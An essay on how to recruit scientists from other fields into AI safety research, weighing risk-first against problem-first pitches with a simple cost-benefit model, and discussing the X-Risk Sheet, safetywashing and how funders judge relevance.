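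A reader of the memo worried that a narrower pitch would make it harder for people in a movement to change their minds. If effective altruists had taught only their conclusions in the early 2010s, without the reasoning, they might have taken much longer to decide that AI was important. Giving scientists a research problem without explaining its purpose carries the same risk, because it tells them little more than that the problem is worth solving. If alignment researchers later decide that working on error bounds for small networks was a mistake, a physicist who never knew why they wanted those bounds can't judge whether they are right.

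Nate Soares, whose book with Yudkowsky predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, favours speaking much more bluntly about the danger. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by MIRI, the non-profit Yudkowsky founded, he argues that people notice embarrassment and will treat your fear as shameful if you do. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest worry the other guests would voice was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

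Soares also thinks that diluted messages make people suspicious. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI companies to file what were roughly annual safety reports. Soares asks why supporters who really thought everyone might die would ask for annual reports. Opponents of regulation saw an ordinary attempt to burden a growing industry. One of the bill's drafters concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

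The response to the book is better evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five gave strong praise, which surprised even Soares. But he also mentions, less prominently, that most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that is more informative for someone who wants to recruit scientists. Praising a book also takes only an afternoon, far less than the years it takes to change fields. So Soares has shown that bluntness works better with some audiences than many people expected, but a letter about error bounds is for a different audience.

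A recruiter can be open about a fear without presenting it as obvious, by saying that the danger seems serious, that plenty of good scientists disagree, and that nobody knows the probability. Dana and colleagues, whose programmes depend on motivated people, advise others who run such programmes to "always tell the truth and reveal your uncertainties". They say this helps in the long run, though they offer no figures.

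### What would she resent finding out?

Suppose the physicist took the job three years ago believing it was about hospitals, and has just learned that the people who recruited her are worried about extinction. She probably won't mind that the first letter was about a small network, since she liked the network. She may mind a good deal that she left her work on magnets without knowing what her new colleagues were trying to do, because that was the decision in which she gave up the most and for which she most needed the information.

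Some of what she learns could affect her career. Her funders may care little about hospitals, and may end her grant if they decide that the bound won't help with dangerous systems. Colleagues may associate her with a movement she never chose to join. She might also learn that the recruiter knew of a more important problem that suited her just as well, but didn't mention it because explaining its importance would have meant talking about extinction. If she cares about the danger once she hears of it, that is probably the worst discovery, because she could have spent the three years on that problem instead.

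A sceptic could be just as annoyed by a recruiter who told her everything and then kept asking whether she had changed her mind. Agreeing to derive an error bound doesn't commit her to repeated conversations about her probability of doom. The recruiter can explain the purpose clearly once and leave her free to ignore it.

The recruiter can leave this for a later paragraph of the letter, or for a conversation before the scientist accepts the grant, and she will still have the facts when she decides. Starting with the network may help, since researchers in Gates and Burns's study preferred technical introductions. A recruiter who isn't sure whether the letter says enough could ask whether the scientist would feel tricked if she read the email explaining to the funder why she was worth approaching.

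## When do the extra recruits outweigh the drift, and what keeps their work on target?

Suppose a recruiter can write to a few hundred more scientists but must send them all the same kind of letter. The letter about a small network may attract more people than the letter about extinction, though nobody has tested this. A smaller share of those people may work on problems that bear on catastrophe. A short formula shows when the extra recruits make up for the smaller share.

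Let $n$ be the number of recruits and $s$ the on-target share. Let $v$ be the value of an on-target recruit and $c$ the cost of an off-target one, who takes up supervisors' time, grant money and space at conferences. The net gain is

$$n\,[\,s\,v-(1-s)\,c\,].$$

Setting $v = 1$ measures everything in on-target recruits, so $c = 0.1$ means that ten off-target recruits do enough damage to cancel out one on-target recruit. With invented figures:

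| Campaign | $n$ | $s$ | Net gain at $c = 0$ | Net gain at $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-first | 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Problem-first | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Problem-first, with less drift | 40 | 0.3 | 12 | 9.2 |

With no penalty for off-target recruits ($c = 0$), the ordinary problem-first campaign scores 8 and the risk-first campaign scores 7. At $c = 0.1$, the scores are 4.8 and 6.7, because the problem-first campaign has 32 off-target recruits and the risk-first campaign has only 3. The problem-first campaign scores higher only when $c$ is below about 0.034.

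The problem-first approach regains the lead if drift falls slightly. At $c = 0.1$ its gain is $44s - 4$, which reaches 6.7 when $s$ is about 0.24. With 40 recruits, that means ten people working on relevant problems instead of eight. A recruiter in this position should probably focus less on the wording of the letter and more on what happens to the people who answer it.

With enough money, the recruiter should run both campaigns, since each has a positive gain. Extra recruits make things worse only when $s$ falls below $c/(v+c)$, which is about 9% here. But $c$ probably rises as a field fills up. A supervisor with free time loses little by spending it on an off-target student. Once supervisors have no free time left, the next such student takes time from someone whose work matters, which weakens the case for the bigger campaign.

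### What the formula leaves out

Scientists differ enormously in talent, and a bigger campaign is more likely to recruit someone exceptional, but most of its extra talent is in people whom somebody still has to redirect. If one scientist in 50 is exceptional, the bigger campaign's 40 recruits include at least one 55% of the time, and the smaller campaign's 10 recruits only 18% of the time. But an exceptional scientist who works on galaxies doesn't help. The bigger campaign has 8 on-target recruits and a 15% chance that at least one of them is exceptional, while the smaller campaign has 7 and a 13% chance.

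Recruits also change what they work on after the recruiter stops counting. If a quarter of the 32 off-target recruits later take up relevant problems, the gain rises from 4.8 to 13.6. If instead half of the 8 on-target recruits go back to their old subjects, the gain falls from 4.8 to 0.4.

Off-target work can do ordinary good, such as making hospital software safer, but the formula includes only the harm that such work does to work on catastrophe. For someone who thinks the ordinary good makes up for that harm, $c$ is zero, and the problem-first campaign is ahead again.

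Research that speeds up AI capabilities can do far more harm than research that only wastes time. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this side effect a capabilities externality. One of their examples is truthfulness, which researchers can improve by making a model more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. Improving accuracy also makes the model more capable in general, so Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather safety researchers work on calibration and honesty. Both on-target and off-target recruits can speed up capabilities. If one of the 32 off-target recruits does 3 units of harm this way instead of 0.1, the gain drops from 4.8 to 1.9.

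The formula also treats relevance as all or nothing. A cost-effectiveness model built for the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, used a sliding scale, on which research on trojans (hidden functions that an attacker plants in a model) was 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and research on power aversion was 100 times as relevant. A real $65,000 contest on trojans came out as useful as 26 years of a typical scientist's work on adversarial robustness, and an imagined $50,000 contest on power aversion as useful as 490 years of that work. The relevance ratings were the beliefs of people who ran or knew the programmes, and the modellers admitted that two plausible views of relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. They wanted future studies to compare participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group.

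### Redirecting people or turning them away

In the formula, moving one recruit from an irrelevant problem to a relevant one adds $v + c$, or 1.1, while rejecting that recruit adds only $c$, or 0.1. So when a field has room for everyone who applies, redirecting one such recruit adds as much as rejecting eleven.

Suppose reviewers screen the 40 problem-first recruits, accepting 80% of the on-target ones and 20% of the others. On average they keep 6.4 people from each group, so the on-target share rises from 20% to 50%. But the net gain rises only from 4.8 to about 5.8, still less than the risk-first campaign's, because the reviewers turned away some people who would have done useful work.

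Screening is much more valuable when there are more applicants than places. If 200 people with the same mix apply for 40 grants, the same reviewers can fill all 40 from a pool that is half on target, for a gain of 18. UK AISI was in roughly this position, with over 800 applications and 60 grants, whereas a university department trying to persuade one physicist has no surplus of applicants to choose from.

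Funders can redirect newcomers most directly by choosing the problems. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas in a call for technical safety proposals with a planned budget of roughly $40 million. It starred its favourites, including one on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, and marked some others with a dagger to signal a high bar. A physicist can pick a starred topic without sharing the funder's fears, though she would know of them, because Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* states that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people".

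This depends on the funder's judgement, and one mistake can misdirect dozens of projects at once. Hendrycks and Mazeika published rough ratings of 12 problems by importance, neglect and tractability. Honesty and power aversion got the top mark for both importance and neglect. Transparency got the top mark for importance and the bottom mark for the other two. They said such ratings can guide an individual researcher, but warned against using them to guide grantmakers or a whole field, because the crowded problems would become neglected if everyone abandoned them.

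A newcomer may also not notice when her chosen problem turns out to be the wrong one. She needs regular contact with someone who has a threat model, a worked-out account of how a dangerous system might behave and do harm. UK AISI had its shortlisted applicants work with its team to sharpen their "theory of change", the steps by which the research is supposed to reduce the risk. That helps with the proposal, but the work can still drift later, for example if the colleague with the galaxy data turns up in the second year.

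Longer pairing takes more time from the experienced people whom off-target recruits already distract. Suppose the mentor's time is worth 0.05 per recruit, or 2 for all 40, and raises the on-target share from 0.2 to 0.3. The gain is then 9.2 − 2 = 7.2, which is still more than the risk-first campaign gains. In general, at $c = 0.1$, a safeguard that raises $s$ by ten percentage points is worth having if it uses resources worth less than 0.11 per recruit. I expect mentoring would often meet that threshold for the first few recruits, but not once the good mentors were busy.

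### Writing down what a result is for

It is much less burdensome to have researchers write a paragraph on how their result would bear on a dangerous system. If the physicist writes, "Error bounds make AI more reliable," she hasn't committed herself to anything specific. She could instead make three claims that a reader can dispute: that people may one day use a monitor to look for deception in a network's internal activity, that her bound limits how often the monitor can be wrong, and that the bound assumes the network behaves the same in a test as in use.

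The paragraph should include a number where possible. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines. A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. Critch's example of a million chances of extinction called for more than six. If the physicist's bound guarantees two, anyone can see how far there is to go. Hendrycks and Mazeika would still count her result as progress, since each added nine makes failure ten times less likely.

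They also defend research on small stand-ins for future problems, which they call microcosms, because a fully realistic version may be too hard to study with current methods. This is a good defence of the physicist's small network, provided she can name the property it shares with the systems people fear.

For benchmarks, Ren and colleagues recommend that authors report the correlation with general capability, because they found it hard to predict which tests would measure something distinct from it. They also compared safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model. On MT-Bench, one of the standard alignment tests, the correlation between the two was 79.8%, so a company could probably improve its ranking just by training a bigger model. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest a similar check for new methods, which is to measure how much the safety score improved and then whether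 ordinary accuracy improved too. Both checks are easy to run and fairly hard to manipulate, but plenty of irrelevant work would pass them.

### Fifteen questions about existential risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the explanatory paragraph into a form, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to attach to their papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which they define as a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The form has 15 questions. Authors answer seven of them in writing:

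- How is the work meant to reduce existential risk?
- Which hazards does it affect directly, such as deception or power-seeking?
- Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly, such as monitoring tools or safety culture?
- In what future scenario could this line of research prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life?
- How does it improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
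- How might it hasten capabilities or a catastrophe?
- What else is uncertain?

The other eight are boxes, and a tick is usually a warning. Authors tick one if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions or haven't been demonstrated on leading models. They tick another if the method depends heavily on human reliability, and another if it sacrifices capability or profit, since competing companies may then refuse to use it. Four boxes concern capabilities, including one for skills that general intelligence or education predicts in people, because a model would probably acquire such skills anyway as it became more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer settles whether a paper is relevant.

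The form does not require authors to say how likely a catastrophe is, so even a complete sceptic could fill it in honestly. It therefore suits the optional version of problem-first recruitment, but not the silent one.

The physicist would have to tick the box about theoretical assumptions and leading models, since her bound covers one small network. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer experiments and are openly doubtful about abstract, theoretical safety research, so a theorist may reasonably feel that the form is biased against her. Under possible harms, she might write that people who understand networks better can also build more capable ones. She could admit her assumption about tests under the last question, but she would do so only if she knew why the assumption might fail, so the form works much better for someone with a mentor.

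Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five published papers, two of their own and three by other people. Some contain useful admissions. In the sheet for one of their own papers, which tested whether agents behave morally in 25 text adventure games, they concede that the games offer few opportunities to seek power. They also concede that the team sped up widely used language model software, which helps capabilities research a little. In a sheet on a method for finding trojans, they note that the work could be irrelevant if planted trojans look nothing like the hidden functions of future systems.

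A less reassuring example is the 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues on defending image classifiers against tiny changes to images, which thousands of other papers followed. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a decent case for it. They argue that a powerful system pursuing a flawed objective is like an attacker who will find every flaw, so methods for resisting attackers could help make objectives harder to game. But they admit that the mathematical limit on the size of the changes may not matter for objectives.

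I think both statements are fair, and that thousands of later papers could have passed by copying them. The form covers one paper at a time, so a reader can't tell from it that a field has already published a thousand papers on the same convenient simplification, or that the next one will add almost nothing.

The question about indirect effects is also very easy to answer. Four of Hendrycks and Mazeika's five examples cite an improvement in safety culture, and almost any safety paper could probably do the same. Contributing factors do matter, and Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that engineers in other industries have learned not to look only for a single direct cause of an accident.

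### A formality, or something to argue with?

Hendrycks recommended the form in the comments on Scholl's post about safetywashing, as a way to make researchers explain their thinking and show that they weren't just advancing capabilities. It reminded one reader of the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before running an experiment. The reader recalled that most students did what they had wanted to do anyway and then "hurriedly gerrymandered that questionnaire right before the deadline", while the conscientious ones used it to show how well they could tick boxes.

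The reader's example was the sheet in a new paper by Hendrycks's group on using AI to forecast world events. According to the sheet, better forecasts could help political leaders cope with the turbulence that AI creates. The reader had spent about two years building a forecasting platform for questions about AI, but stopped after deciding that it didn't really matter for alignment. The reader argued that nearly any AI paper can be made to sound helpful at that level of abstraction. Widespread use of the sheets might even increase safetywashing, by pressing researchers with nothing to say about safety to say something.

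Someone who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought people exploit vagueness far more. Without a sheet, the forecasting team could have privately told each funder a different story about why its work was relevant, and critics would have had nothing to quote. A written answer is the same for every audience. Because everyone gets the same questions, authors also can't discuss only the points that flatter them. A team doing capabilities research has to admit it or publish a contorted argument that others can attack.

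The exchange supports this reply, because the objector quoted a sentence from the sheet and disputed it from experience, as the form is meant to allow. But this happened on a forum full of people who care about the subject, in a discussion that one of the form's creators had joined, and most appendices get no such attention. Authors have a reason to take the questions seriously if a funder or reviewer has to read the answers and can refuse a grant because of them. Otherwise, I expect most authors to answer the way the psychology students did.

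Hendrycks's colleague seems to have seen this. Wary of every conference adopting the form, the colleague proposed requiring it only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose writers want safety funding. That would avoid pushing uninterested researchers into talking about safety.

Some researchers did use the form. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which looks for contradictions between a model's answers when people can't easily verify them, has an unusually candid sheet. It marks direct effects "Not applicable" because the work detects unsafe systems and offers no advice on building safe ones. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of attacks on models' safeguards, was co-written by Hendrycks and Mazeika, who invented the form. Its sheet lists malicious use, eroded epistemics (a decline in people's ability to reason and find the truth), deception and power-seeking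 as hazards the work directly affects. The overview explains only the effect on malicious use, so even the form's inventors may have claimed slightly too much for their own work.

Money may have encouraged some authors too. A 2022 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, set aside $50,000 for papers that adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. But filling in the form doesn't seem to have become standard practice. Completed forms dated after early 2024 are hard to find, and no major conference or funder appears to require one.

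### How funders check relevance now

Funders have mostly kept the question and dropped the form. For the round it awarded in February 2026, UK AISI assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability before shortlisting. In 2025, Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its list of areas. Its *Request for Proposals* for tests of what AI agents can do goes further and makes relevance to global catastrophic risk a necessary criterion, so an excellent benchmark on an irrelevant skill should fail.

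Other funders leave more room for judgement. According to *Our grantmaking process*, ARM Fund prefers applicants who can explain concretely how their work would reduce AI risk, but it will also back promising projects whose case is vaguer. ARIA, a British government research agency with a programme on safeguarded AI, has expert reviewers score proposals against fixed criteria and expects each proposal to be strong on some and weak on others. Its programme directors then recommend a set of projects that together fit the programme's goals.

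This flexibility makes sense because a scientist from outside the field is likely to write a clumsy account of how her work bears on catastrophe, even if the work is excellent, while someone who has spent years on alignment forums can write a fluent one for almost anything. Judging the written account strictly could therefore reject the people problem-first recruitment is meant to attract. UK AISI helps applicants with the account after a first screening, which seems a sensible compromise, though applicants who write badly still have to pass that screening.

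These checks mostly happen before the work begins, when the physicist's proposal is still about monitors and deception. A funder could ask her the same question again when she applies for more money and compare her two answers. If the first was about catching a system that hides its aims and the second is about classifying galaxies, reviewers don't need a theory of AI risk to see that the work has drifted.
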